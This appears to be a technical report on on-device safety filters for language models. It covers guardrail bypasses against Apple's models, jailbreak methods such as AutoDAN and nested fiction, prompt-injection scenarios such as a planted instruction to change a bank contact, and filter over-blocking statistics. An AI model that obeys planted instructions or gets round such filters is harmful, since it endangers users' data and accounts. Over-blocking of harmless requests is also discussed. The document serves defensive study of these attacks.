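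Researchers at RSAC tried to bypass these protections. Apple had published few details, but the team inferred from its experiments that Apple uses a similar design, in which every call from an app passes through an input filter and an output filter. RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?* reports that the attack got past both filters and the model's own refusals in 76% of tests on 100 random prompts. Given the sample size, the true rate could plausibly be between about 67% and 83%.

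The filters were vulnerable because they checked the text in a different form from the one the user saw. Normalisation is meant to prevent this, and the case shows that it has to cover the model's answers as well as its input.

Two filters can stop few more attacks than one if they share the same blind spots. Apple's talk compares layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese, where a problem gets through only if the holes line up. If each filter misses 10% of attacks, 1% get past both when the misses are independent, but 10% do when both filters miss the same attacks. A shared normalisation step before the filters would remove some shared blind spots, but any character it handles wrongly would create the same weakness in both filters.

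RSAC reported the attack to Apple on 15 October 2025. Apple then strengthened the affected systems and released the protections in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4. AppleInsider covered the findings on 9 April 2026. RSAC does not describe the fix, so it is unclear whether Apple added normalisation or did something else, such as retraining its filters.

RSAC found no sign that anyone had used the attack against real users. It estimated that between 100,000 and 1 million people had apps that exposed them to it. The range is wide because the team estimated the number of users from App Store reviews, assuming that between 0.5% and 5% of customers write one. RSAC also warns that an attacker could have manipulated health data or family videos in such apps. That is plausible if an app gives the model access to them, but the researchers report no test in which they took or changed a user's data. The 76% measures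 only how often they controlled the model's output.

Apple's guardrails have also blocked harmless requests. The company says it adjusted them in iOS 26.4 to reduce false positives, with further improvements to come in iOS 27. During the iOS 27 beta, the developer of a snooker app complained in another forum thread, *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*, that the default guardrails blocked "Tell me about Judd Trump", a request about a professional snooker player. A more permissive setting solved the problem for plain text, but not for the structured answers the app needed.

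The developer could not tell what had triggered the block, though the surname is a likely cause. Apple describes its guardrails as trained. The maintainer of a blocklist could look for the name and delete it, but a trained filter may have no single entry to remove.

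## Choosing a trained filter that fits on the device

A trained filter learns from labelled examples instead of following hand-written rules, so it can catch a paraphrase that isn't on any blocklist. Trained filters range in size from millions to billions of parameters. Some detect harmful topics, while others detect attempts to manipulate the model.

### From a prompt to a score

Most small filters use an encoder, a language model that turns text into numbers and does not write text itself. The encoder splits the prompt into tokens and gives each token a list of numbers. It then adjusts those lists over several layers, so that "shoot" ends up with different numbers beside "portrait" than beside "burglar". Finally, it condenses the whole prompt into one list, and a last step multiplies those numbers by learned weights to get a raw score, z, for each label. Chen (2026), in *COGNIT-Guard*,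 uses the standard formula for turning raw scores into a probability:

P(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe))

If the raw scores are 1.5 for unsafe and −0.5 for safe, the result is 0.88. The app blocks the prompt if the result exceeds its threshold. In an example from Meta's *Prompt Guard* documentation, "Hello, world!" scores 0.001.

A filter's score of 0.88 doesn't necessarily mean that 88% of prompts with that score are unsafe. Chen found that the average gap between a filter's confidence and its accuracy was 13 percentage points for a simple classifier based on word counts, and about 1 point for an encoder after further training.

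A filter can also score several categories separately. The filter in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) gives each prompt seven scores, for categories such as self-harm and hate speech. A developer can then be stricter about one category without retraining the filter.

Larger guard models write their verdict as text, usually "safe" or "unsafe" followed by a category. Some write out their reasoning first, which would be slow on a phone. At the speed Chang and colleagues measured for Gemini Nano, 100 tokens of reasoning would take about nine seconds. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained an encoder and a reasoning guard on the same data, then removed only the reasoning, which did not reduce accuracy. The encoder also caught far more harmful prompts at a very low false-positive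 rate. Na suggests that current benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to help, so the result may not hold for harder cases.

### Memory, delay, battery and text length

Memory is often the first obstacle. *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (Fedorov, Plawiak et al., 2024) identifies it as the main bottleneck on many phones, because an app that claims a large block of memory can hit operating system limits. At 16 bits per weight, a 15-million-parameter filter takes up about 30 MB, while a 7-billion-parameter guard takes up 14 GB, more than an iPhone 17 Pro's total memory.

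A filter's delay varies from one check to the next, and an average doesn't show how long the slowest checks take. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) combines a small embedding model with a simple classifier. Its median delay was 41 milliseconds, but the slowest 1% of requests took about 326 milliseconds or more.

Developers sometimes run a cheap filter first and use a larger one only for doubtful cases. Chen's cheap filter settled 94.6% of prompts by itself, yet the combination averaged 42 milliseconds, while the larger model alone took 22. The cheap filter ran on an ordinary processor and needed 39 milliseconds for each prompt, so it cost more time than it saved. (Chen used server hardware, with a specialised AI chip for the larger model.)

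Battery figures are scarce, but energy use can be roughly estimated from the amount of arithmetic a model does. A language model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it processes. On the same text, a 15-million-parameter filter therefore does about one two-hundredth of the arithmetic of a 3-billion-parameter main model, and a 1-billion-parameter guard does about a third. Battery life is therefore a reason to avoid a large guard, but only a weak reason to avoid a small encoder.

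The last limit is how much text the filter can process at once. For the manipulation detectors tested in *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), this ranged from 512 to 2,048 tokens. A 2,000-token recipe page is too long for a 512-token filter, so the app has to check it in pieces. If the pieces overlap by 64 tokens to avoid cutting a sentence in half, the page needs five checks.

Five checks also mean five chances of a false alarm. If each piece of harmless text has an independent 1% chance of triggering the filter, the whole page has a chance of 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. Splitting also does not fully solve the problem, because a filter can miss instructions that are spread thinly across a long text (*GuardNet*, 2026).

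### How LiteLMGuard works

Nakka and colleagues tested their filter, LiteLMGuard, on phones, making it one of the few with published measurements from the devices it is meant for. They had first tried keyword rules, which failed to generalise, and then trained a classifier to decide whether the main model should answer a prompt.

For training data, Nakka and colleagues took 61 categories of harm from an existing list. For each category, they asked GPT-4o to write 20 prompts that it could answer and 20 that it could not, which produced 2,440 prompts in total. The method is quick, but the labels depend on GPT-4o's predictions about its own refusals. The harmless prompts come from the same sensitive categories as the harmful ones, so the filter trains on borderline questions, but the data probably contains few everyday requests, such as summarising a recipe.

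The researchers trained seven classifiers and chose ELECTRA, an encoder with 15 million parameters. Its accuracy was 97.75%, compared with 93.44% for the least accurate of the seven. Adapting each of the pre-trained models took between 5 and 30 minutes on a single graphics card, which is short enough for a developer to repeat the process for a particular app.

ELECTRA's error rates are consistent with seven mistakes on one label and four on the other in a test set of 488 prompts, a fifth of the data. The filter therefore wrongly blocked either 2.9% or 1.6% of the harmless prompts, depending on which label the researchers counted as positive.

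The researchers then put the filter in an Android chat app with seven main models of 1.9 to 3.8 billion parameters. They tested it with 50 harmful requests from the AdvBench collection and 120 from another called Behaviors, sending each request plainly and in two published kinds of disguise. DeepInception wraps the request in nested fiction, and AutoDAN searches automatically for wording that gets past a model's refusals.

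The weaker models improved enormously. Without the filter, Phi-2 gave unsafe answers to 84% of the plain Behaviors requests, 95% of those in nested fiction and 96% of the AutoDAN versions. With the filter, Nakka and colleagues measured 3%, 0% and 17.5%. They summarise each result as a relative reduction:

reduction = 1 − (unsafe share with the filter / unsafe share without it)

For Phi-2 and AutoDAN, the relative reduction is 1 − 17.5/95.8, or about 82%. The average across models and attacks was at least 87%. The percentage means little when a model gave few unsafe answers without the filter. For example, Llama-3.2 gave one unsafe answer to the 50 plain AdvBench requests, and the filter cut that to none, which counts as a 100% reduction.

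The average delay of about 135 milliseconds comes from tests on three phones, a OnePlus 12, a Pixel 8 and a Samsung S21, although some checks on the Pixel took up to 480 milliseconds. Jailbreak prompts took about as long as plain ones, even though they surround the request with extra text. The filter may always process the same number of tokens, padding short prompts and cutting long ones, which would explain the similar times. Developers should check whether the filter cuts long prompts before using it on them.

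### Why 94% accuracy is weaker than it sounds

Nakka and colleagues compared LiteLMGuard with guards that normally run on servers. This table combines their results for the two collections, showing the share of 170 harmful requests that each filter blocked.

| Filter | Plain requests | Nested fiction | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLMGuard | 94% | 100% | 87% |
| ShieldGemma | 88% | 100% | 99% |
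| Llama Guard 3 | 97% | 89% | 74% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 91% | 77% | 46% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 96% | 2% | 54% |

LiteLMGuard needs perhaps 30 MB, yet its overall accuracy was 94%, second only to ShieldGemma's. The ShieldGemma and Llama Guard models have at least 7 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as LiteLMGuard.

However, every request in the test was harmful, so this accuracy does not measure false alarms. The only evidence on false alarms comes from the harmless prompts that GPT-4o wrote, which resemble the training data.

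LiteLMGuard also blocked more requests when they were wrapped in nested fiction than when they were stated plainly, even though a disguise should make a harmful request harder to recognise. The filter may be reacting to the wrapper itself. If so, it might also block a harmless request in the same wrapper, such as a pupil's question about how to end a story within a story. Putting harmless requests into each disguise would be an easy way to find out.

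To check whether the test requests resembled the training prompts, the researchers compared every training prompt with each of the 120 Behaviors requests. Only 124 of the 292,800 pairs were highly similar. This is limited reassurance, because those 124 pairs could involve a handful of the requests or nearly all of them. The researchers could have reported how many requests had a close match in the training data.

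AutoDAN searches for wording that fools the main model, but the researchers did not search for wording that fools LiteLMGuard. They recommend training the filter against more sophisticated attackers, but left that for future work. The results are good evidence only that a small filter can stop plain harmful requests and some existing jailbreaks.

### Prompt Guard 2 and attempts to override instructions

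LiteLMGuard screens for requests that a model should not answer, while Meta's Prompt Guard 2 screens for manipulation, regardless of topic. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, the filter labels a prompt malicious if the text contains an explicit attempt to override earlier instructions, whether or not the request is harmful. It should therefore let through a plain request for dangerous information, as well as most harmless questions about dangerous subjects.

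The model comes in versions with 22 million and 86 million parameters. These figures cover only what Meta calls the backbone and exclude the token embedding table, so the files are larger than the names suggest. Both versions process 512 tokens at a time.

Meta tested them on a private collection of attacks and harmless prompts, separate from the training data. With the threshold set to block 1% of the harmless English prompts, the larger version caught 97.5% of attacks and the smaller one 88.7%. The first Prompt Guard caught only 21.2% at the same 1% rate, even though it did very well on a common overall measure, scoring a random attack higher than a random harmless prompt 98.7% of the time. This can happen when a few harmless prompts score so high that the threshold has to be set above the scores of most attacks.

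On an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, the smaller version took 19 milliseconds per check and the larger one 92, so these times can't be compared with LiteLMGuard's 135 milliseconds on phones. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* recommends the smaller version for English text on limited hardware. It is noticeably weaker in other languages because its base model was trained mainly on English.

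Meta also tested both versions in AgentDojo, where AI agents do tasks while exposed to planted instructions meant to divert them. At a setting that reduced the agents' usefulness by 3%, the larger version prevented 81.2% of attacks and the smaller one 78.4%. The best of three competing detectors prevented 22.2%. These figures come from Meta itself, which warns that attackers may find ways around the filter once they design attacks against it.

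Prompt Guard 2 may still miss the frying pan advertisement, because a sentence asking AI assistants to recommend a pan adds an instruction without telling the model to disregard any others. The first version had a separate label for text that might lead a model to follow unintended instructions, but Meta dropped the label because it was too broad to be useful. Prompt Guard 2 would give an app that summarises web pages some protection, mainly against cruder injections.

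### Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4, an early guard for phones

In 2024, Meta showed that a guard model with over a billion parameters could run on a phone. The model, Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4, detects harmful topics in prompts and answers and outputs its verdict as text. Fedorov and colleagues made it by shrinking a general language model from 2.8 GB to 440 MB.

They first removed four of the model's 16 layers and narrowed the rest, which reduced its size to 2.1 GB. Storing most weights at 4 bits cut that to 0.9 GB, and doing the same for the table of numbers that represent tokens cut it to about 0.5 GB. A general model chooses each token from about 128,000 possibilities, but this guard needs only 20, enough to write "safe", "unsafe" and the category numbers. Deleting the connections to the other tokens saved another 131 MB. To recover some of the lost accuracy, the researchers also trained the small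 model to imitate a guard with 8 billion parameters, a technique called distillation.

On a Motorola phone, the guard took up to 2.5 seconds to produce its first token, which is a long wait before the main model starts. An app that also checks the main model's answer has to wait again.

In Meta's internal English test, the compressed guard had a false positive rate of 8.4%, compared with 9.0% for the uncompressed 1-billion-parameter version. But compression raised the rate in other languages, from 1.2% to 7.2% in French and from 6.0% to 13.5% in German. A developer who tested the compressed guard only in English would have missed these increases.

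### Compact guards released in 2026

Several newer guards do the same job with less computation. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues distilled the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 into small classifiers, using its labels for about 97,000 prompts. Their encoder takes about 24 milliseconds per prompt on an ordinary CPU. They did not test it on phones.

Unlike Nakka and colleagues, da Cruz Filho and colleagues noticed that they could not measure false alarms with their collections of harmful prompts, so they set aside 600 harmless ones. Many of these superficially resemble violations, which makes the test demanding. The smallest of the text-writing classifiers blocked 3.8% of them, and the guard that supplied its labels blocked 4.8%. The difference is about six prompts, too few to show which is better, but it suggests that shrinking a guard does not necessarily make it block more harmless prompts.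 The larger guard still did better on a set of clearly worded prompts.

These classifiers cover seven kinds of harmful content, and their developers deliberately left out jailbreaks and prompt injections. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) describes compact encoders that also screen for harmful content, as well as private data. One took 19 milliseconds per request on an A100, compared with 744 for WildGuard, a much larger guard, and came close to WildGuard's accuracy on prompts. It was weaker at classifying answers and handling several languages.

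Harmful-topic filters tend to flag legitimate questions about sensitive subjects. Chen tested an encoder with 322 million parameters on 238 harmless questions about law and compliance, such as whether a certain act is a crime, and it flagged 85 of them (36%). After training on similar questions, it flagged one. However, its accuracy on a general safety benchmark fell from 60.3% to 56.8%, and recovered only when Chen mixed general examples back into the training. Developers who adapt a filter to their own app should also include general examples in the training.

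Some manipulation detectors have even worse problems. *Passing the Test You Trained On* tested popular detectors on README files, which explain how to use a piece of software, and two of them flagged every harmless passage. *GuardNet* describes those two as prominent small filters that are highly accurate on text resembling their training data. These results suggest that even a popular filter needs to be tested on the kind of text the app will handle.

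Sheltron, one of the newer detectors, can take the user's request as a separate input, which could help it catch the frying pan advertisement. None of the other detectors in that comparison could use the request.

*MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) describes a guard that checks actions instead of prompts. It is for phone agents, which are models that operate apps by tapping and typing. Before each step, the guard examines the screen, the proposed action and up to three earlier steps. It also keeps a record of what the user has authorised, because the relevant fact may have appeared much earlier. For instance, if the user asked the agent to pay a number given in a message, the guard needs that number when the agent chooses a recipient several screens later.

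The 2-billion-parameter version intercepted 76.2% of violations in a test of 210 harmful sequences, each with a harmless counterpart. It intervened too early in 5.2%, compared with 58.6% for the same base model without the special training. At 4 bits per weight, each check took a median of 4.7 seconds on a Snapdragon 8 Elite, a flagship phone chip. Checking every step of a ten-step task would add about 47 seconds. That delay may be acceptable before a payment but would be hard to tolerate in a chat.

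### Reading the main model's activations

A main model does a great deal of work on a prompt before it writes anything, and a filter can reuse that work. As the model processes the text, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token. These numbers, called activations, reflect what the model has worked out about the text so far. A small classifier can learn which patterns accompany harmful prompts. (Anthropic uses classifiers of this kind, known as probes, in the cloud.)

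Mia, Molto and colleagues (2026), in *GUARD-SLM*, use the activations of the prompt's last token, which can draw on everything before it. They take the list from a single layer, such as layer 13, and rescale each number by its average and spread in the training data. The classifier, a support vector machine, then compares the result with stored training examples. Its measure of similarity is

K(u, v) = exp(−γ‖u − v‖²)

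where u and v are two lists of activations, ‖u − v‖ is the distance between them, and γ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. If γ times the squared distance is 0.1, the similarity is 0.90. If it is 3, the similarity is only 0.05. The classifier adds up these similarities, with positive weights for harmful examples and negative ones for harmless examples. If the total is above a cutoff, the app refuses the prompt before the model writes a word. Otherwise, the model continues from the work it has already done.

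The researchers had 94,320 prompts, including 52,000 harmless ones. They tested the method on Llama-2-7B against nine kinds of jailbreak. Eight never succeeded, and the ninth succeeded in 0.74% of attempts, but two of the nine had rarely worked even on the unprotected model. A rival defence that adds safety instructions to the prompt kept every attack's success rate below 4% without access to activations, but it needed about 200 extra tokens and took much longer.

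The layer-by-layer results raise the same suspicion as LiteLMGuard's. For plain harmful requests to Llama-2-7B, detection accuracy rose from 53% at the first layer to 99.5% by the middle of the model, as one would expect if the meaning of a text emerges gradually. But most of the jailbreaks were already detectable with 100% accuracy at the first layer. The classifier may simply have learned what those jailbreaks look like, since the training data included all nine kinds used in the test, though not the same prompts. Mia and colleagues left adaptive attacks for future work, and they report no false positive rate.

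Their main models also had 7 billion parameters and ran on data-centre hardware, so the method's "minimal overhead" is unproven on phones. The classifier needs no second language model, but its stored examples can take up a lot of space. In *SALLIE* (2026), which uses a similar method for text and images, one set of reference data was 10.4 GB before the researchers compressed it to about 0.3 GB. *ADTGuard* (2026) avoids this storage problem with a trained module of 15.6 million parameters, about the size of LiteLMGuard. It was competitive with separate guards of 4 to 12 billion parameters, but it relies on an 8-billion-parameter main model, which is larger than most phones can run.

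The bigger obstacle is access to the activations. An app that calls Gemini Nano or Apple's model gets only text back, so only the vendor could add such a classifier. Developers who ship their own open-weight model can add one, but they have to train it for that model and retest it after every model update or change in quantisation. The filter is also no longer independent of the main model, which matters if a supplier has tampered with that model. Because the main model has to process the prompt first, classifying a long web page can take several seconds. This adds little delay if the page is harmless, because the model had to process it anyway.

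### The options side by side

| Filter | Size | Delay | What it detects | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLMGuard | 15 million parameters | About 135 ms on phones | Harmful requests | Blocked 94% of harmful prompts. False alarms measured only on prompts like its training data. |
| Prompt Guard 2, small | 22 million (backbone) | 19 ms on an A100 | Explicit manipulation, mainly in English | Caught 88.7% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate in Meta's private test. |
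| Prompt Guard 2, large | 86 million (backbone) | 92 ms on an A100 | Explicit manipulation in several languages | Caught 97.5% of English attacks in the same test. |
| Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 (2024) | 1.1 billion, 440 MB | Up to 2.5 s to the first token on a phone | Harmful topics | 8.4% false positives in English, 13.5% in German. |
| Encoder distilled from Llama Guard 3 | 10 to 100 times smaller than the 8-billion-parameter original | About 24 ms on an ordinary processor | Harmful topics | Tested on harmful and harmless prompts, but not on phones. |
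| MobileGrail | 2 billion | 4.7 s per action on a phone | Actions the user did not authorise | Intercepted 76.2% of violations and intervened too early in 5.2% of cases. |
| GUARD-SLM | A small classifier attached to a 7-billion-parameter model | 0.43 s on data-centre hardware | Harmful requests and known jailbreaks | At most 0.74% of jailbreaks succeeded. No false positive rate. |

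## Setting the blocking threshold

A developer who chooses a trained filter also has to set its blocking threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but blocks more harmless prompts.

Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025), in *PromptShield*, measured the trade-off for the first version of Meta's Prompt Guard:

| Threshold | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22.8% | 2.9% |
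| 0.999 | 17.0% | 1.8% |
| 0.99988 | 12.8% | 1.0% |

More than half of the harmless prompts that the filter blocked at a threshold of 0.5 scored above 0.999. A developer who tried only round numbers such as 0.7 and 0.9 would miss the thresholds above 0.999, which are needed to let most of these prompts through.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose, purely for illustration, that an app receives 10,000 prompts, 10 of them hostile, and that its filter errs on 2.25% of each kind. (LiteLMGuard's accuracy of 97.75% implies that overall error rate.) The filter catches about 10 attacks and wrongly blocks about 225 harmless prompts, so only about 4% of its alarms are right. In general, if a share r of prompts is hostile, and the filter catches a share c of those and blocks a share f of the harmless ones, then

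share of alarms that are right = rc / (rc + (1 − r)f)

When r is tiny, the result depends mostly on f, the false positive rate. If f were 0.05% and the catch rate stayed the same, the filter would wrongly block about 5 prompts, and two-thirds of the blocked prompts would be real attacks. Someone who sends 30 prompts a day would go from about two wrong blocks every three days to one every two months.

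Unfortunately, the catch rate doesn't stay the same when a developer raises the threshold. Jacob and colleagues trained filters of several sizes on the same data and measured the share of attacks each one caught at different false positive rates:

| Parameters | At 1% | At 0.1% | At 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61 million | 7.6% | 3.1% | 2.6% |
| 223 million | 70.7% | 34.7% | 20.8% |
| 1 billion | 67.3% | 30.8% | 22.3% |
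| 8 billion | 94.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |

At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, the largest filter would catch about 5 of the 10 attacks in the illustration, and the 223-million-parameter filter would catch about 2. The figures in the last column are also the least certain, because 0.05% of the test's roughly 24,000 prompts, including the attacks, is at most about a dozen wrongly blocked prompts.

### Choosing a threshold from harmless prompts

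A filter's score depends on how common attacks were in its training data, so a prompt that scores above a threshold of, say, 0.95 may be much less than 95% likely to be an attack in an app where attacks are rarer. About half of Jacob and colleagues' training prompts were attacks. If a filter trained on such a mixture gives a prompt a score of 0.98, and the score is accurate for that mixture, the odds of an attack there are 49 to 1. In an app where one prompt in 1,000 is hostile, the same evidence gives odds of about 49 to 999, or a probability of roughly 5%.

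A filter's confidence also does not always match its accuracy, as Chen's measurements showed. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) cites earlier work showing that rescaling the scores can help. But rescaling leaves the prompts in the same order, so the filter catches no more attacks at a given false positive rate.

Jacob and colleagues start from the false positive rate they can accept. With 10,000 harmless prompts and a target of 0.1%, a developer would put the threshold between the tenth and eleventh highest scores. The researchers set their own thresholds on the test data, which makes their results look better than they would on new data, and they recommend using separate data. Verifying a low false positive rate takes many prompts. If a filter blocks none of 1,000 harmless prompts, its true false positive rate could still be about 0.3%. To show that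 the rate is below 0.05%, a developer needs about 6,000 harmless prompts, none of which the filter blocks.

The false positive rate also depends on the kind of text, as the README tests in *Passing the Test You Trained On* showed. Another detector in that comparison, ProtectAI v2, flagged 0.5% of harmless web pages and 1.2% of harmless e-mails, but it flagged 30% of the harmless data that an AI agent's tools returned in one benchmark and 67% in another.

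### Harmless prompts with very high scores

Some false alarms remain at any useful threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, trained three injection detectors and tested them on 872 harmless prompts from public collections, chosen because they touched on subjects such as security or how to instruct a language model. The best detector blocked 31% of these prompts, compared with 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts. An ordinary app would receive fewer such prompts, though an assistant for programmers might receive many.

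The researchers then tried thresholds from 0 to 1, but none kept the detectors accurate on the ordinary test while blocking 10% or fewer of the security-related prompts. The best detector's lowest blocking rate at that accuracy averaged 23%. In one training run, the detector scored about a third of a larger set of difficult harmless prompts at 0.9 or more, and most of the rest at 0.1 or less. Because the wrongly blocked prompts scored so high, raising the threshold slightly would unblock few of them.

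Shire and Kim also trained the same detector five times from different random starting points, and the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. A developer who retrains a filter therefore has to set the threshold again, even with the same training data.

### Filters that react to words and layout

A likely reason for these errors is that filters learn what attacks usually look like rather than what makes them attacks. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested this on five filters. They used about 4,000 ordinary harmless prompts and 113 harmless prompts that each contained three words common in attacks, then retested the 113 with those words removed. The table shows the share of prompts each filter blocked.

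| Filter | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with trigger words | Same prompts, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The study compared prompts containing three trigger words against entirely different prompts, so its abstract overstates the result by attributing an increase in false refusals of up to 50% to a single trigger word. Removing the words from the prompts is the fairer test. This cut ProtectAI v2's false alarms by 30 percentage points, which is strong evidence that the filter relies on those words. For LakeraGuard, it removed only 11 points of a 49-point gap, so something else about the prompts must account for the rest.

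Li and colleagues also tested main models trained to resist injected instructions with two methods, StruQ and SecAlign. Each prompt contained two unrelated exam questions. On questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge benchmark, the Mistral model trained with SecAlign failed to answer 1% of the first questions and 90% of the second. The original model failed to answer fewer than 3% of either. Llama 3 gave similar results, but they are harder to interpret because the researchers put its second question in a part of the prompt that these methods teach a model to treat as data, so ignoring it was partly intended.

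The third claim is that the training also hurts performance on unfamiliar topics. The evidence is weak because most of the reported averages match the two-question results, so they cannot separate topic from position.

An input filter could also learn to give text a higher score because of where it appears. For example, many of the attacks in Jacob and colleagues' training data put the planted instruction at the end of a text. Developers can check for this by moving a harmless paragraph to the end of a page and seeing whether its score rises.

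### Retraining PIGuard to block less

Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, call excessive blocking "over-defence". They compared word frequencies in attacks and harmless prompts to find words typical of attacks, such as "ignore". They had GPT-4o-mini write 339 harmless prompts, each containing one to three of these words. The first Prompt Guard let through fewer than 1% of them, and ProtectAI v2 let through 57%. In one example, ProtectAI v2 blocked a user's question about whether they could ignore a warning in their code.

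The researchers tried to reduce such errors in their own filter, InjecGuard. They first trained it normally, then ran it on every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token cannot be an attack, so any token the filter flagged revealed a bias. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless prompts containing combinations of the flagged tokens, added these prompts to the training data, and retrained the filter from scratch.

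Retraining the filter from scratch raised the share of the 339 prompts it let through from 64% to 87%, and the share of attacks it caught from 76% to 77%. Further training of the existing filter raised the share let through only to 68%. The retrained filter still blocked 14% of ordinary harmless prompts, about six times the rate in the earlier illustration.

The test also favoured the method, because the same language model wrote the added prompts and the test prompts in much the same way. When Shire and Kim tried a similar remedy on their own detectors, false alarms nearly disappeared on harmless prompts written like the added ones, but remained common on prompts from public collections.

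*Passing the Test You Trained On* tested Li and Liu's filter, later known as PIGuard, on AgentDojo. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the harmless tool results, enough to interrupt 60% of the agents' tasks. It gave one of those results, a message confirming a password change, a score of 1.00. None of the attackers had adapted to PIGuard, but with the threshold set for 1% false alarms, it caught 2.1% of the planted instructions, compared with 60.9% for the small version of Prompt Guard 2.

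### What a local developer cannot see

A provider that runs a model in the cloud can set its threshold on real traffic, have staff review some of the blocked prompts, and see the effect of a change within hours. The developer of an on-device model normally can't do any of this, because the prompts stay on the device. Collecting them would remove much of the privacy that led people to choose a local model.

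Apple relies partly on volunteers to find prompts that its guardrails wrongly block. In the forum thread *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, developers testing early versions of its framework reported blocks on news stories about deaths, camping questions about purifying water and, in one beta, the question "What is the capital of France?", which worked again in the next beta. An Apple engineer asked them to send in wrongly blocked prompts with their language and region settings, because these settings influence the guardrails.

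App developers often hear about errors from their users. In *Has something in FoundationModels guardrails changed recently?*, a developer describes complaints after requests that used to work began to fail around the release of iOS 26.5. But complaints mostly reveal requests that were blocked by mistake, because users may never notice a successful injection.

When attacks are rare, a developer can still estimate the filter's false positive rate without reading any prompts. Nearly all blocked prompts are then harmless, so the share of prompts blocked is close to the false positive rate. In the illustration, the filter blocks 2.35% of all prompts, and its actual false positive rate is 2.25%. An app could ask users for permission to send only the number of prompts and the number blocked. The developer still needs a set of test attacks to estimate how many attacks the filter misses.

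### Settings on Windows and Apple devices

Developers who use a model built into the operating system can adjust its filter only as far as the vendor allows. Microsoft documents settings for local Windows models such as Phi Silica, which cover hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. For each category, a developer chooses the highest severity to allow, separately for prompts and responses. The default setting, medium, allows severity levels 0 to 3, while low allows only 0 and 1. A first-aid app might keep medium for violence so that people can describe a wound, while an app for children's stories might choose low. (The documentation describes a high setting as unavailable but uses it in sample code.)

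These settings control how severe the content may be. Microsoft's guide gives no error rates for them, so developers still have to test each one. None of the four categories covers prompt injection. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* lists the same four categories for its cloud service, along with an optional classifier for jailbreaks.

Apple's framework has no such scale. The developer selects the guardrails when creating the model, according to *SystemLanguageModel*. The engineer in the forum thread suggested the permissive setting for tasks such as summarising news, saying that it turns the guardrails off, although the model itself may still refuse. The developer of the snooker app found that this setting works only for plain text.

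For other wrongly blocked prompts, Apple advises in *"FoundationModels GenerationError error 2" on iOS 26 beta 3* removing words that might seem sensitive, or adding detail if the prompt is short. Users can't easily remove a word the prompt needs, such as the player's name in a question about a snooker player. Attackers also reword prompts until the filter accepts them.

An operating system update can change these test results. Apple lists three versions of its model, introduced with iOS 26.0, 26.4 and 27.0. It lists no new version for 26.5, when the developer's users began to complain. If that update caused the complaints, Apple may have changed the guardrails without changing the model, so developers should repeat their tests after every update.

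### Responses other than blocking

An app can also respond to a suspicious prompt without blocking it. Akinrele and Gowda discuss classifiers that pass uncertain cases to a larger model or a human reviewer. A phone has no reviewer and may have no larger model, but the app can usually ask the user.

An app can set two thresholds. It discards a web page that scores above the upper one. If the score falls between the two, the app can show a warning, ask the user whether to continue, or process the page with the model's tools switched off so that the model cannot send messages or change files.

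Warnings are easy to add, but at the error rates in the illustration about 23 out of 24 would be false, and people would soon dismiss them without reading. Asking the user to confirm only when the model is about to do something consequential, such as sending an e-mail after reading a suspicious page, would interrupt people far less often. Asking makes sense only when the user is the one at risk, because a pupil trying to get full solutions out of the homework app would agree to continue.

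A false alarm that only switches off the tools does the user little harm, since they still get their summary. An app can therefore set a lower threshold for switching off the tools than for blocking. With the tools off, a planted instruction could still get the frying pan into the summary, but it could not use the model to send the user's messages to a stranger.

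## Limiting the damage when a hostile prompt gets through

Some hostile prompts will get past any input filter, so the rest of the app has to limit what they can do. Suppose an assistant that runs on a phone can read the user's e-mail and edit their contacts. The user asks for a summary of the day's e-mail, which includes a message from a stranger with a hidden instruction to replace the phone number saved for the user's bank. If the assistant follows the instruction, the user may not notice until they next call the bank and reach the stranger instead.

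### Telling the model to distrust outside text

The easiest precaution is a warning in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives the model. Google's *Mitigate prompt injection attacks*, a guide for Android developers, recommends putting outside text between markers and telling the model to ignore any commands between them.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MobileWorldSafety*, measured how much a warning helps. They gave AI agents 142 everyday tasks in 13 Android apps, with hostile instructions planted in messages, web pages and files. Mail was the most common app, with 57 tasks, and 13 tasks involved contacts. The table leaves out runs in which the agent never reached the planted text.

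| Model | Warning | Attack fully or partly succeeded | Task completed safely | Attack failed, task unfinished | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | No | 64 | 58 | 2 | 51.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Yes | 47 | 60 | 20 | 37.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | No | 73 | 48 | 5 | 57.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | 51 | 53 | 19 | 41.5% |

The warning prevented some attacks, but mostly by making the agents leave tasks unfinished. With Qwen, successful attacks fell by 17 and unfinished tasks rose by 18. In the e-mail example, the bank's number would be safe, but the user might not get a summary.

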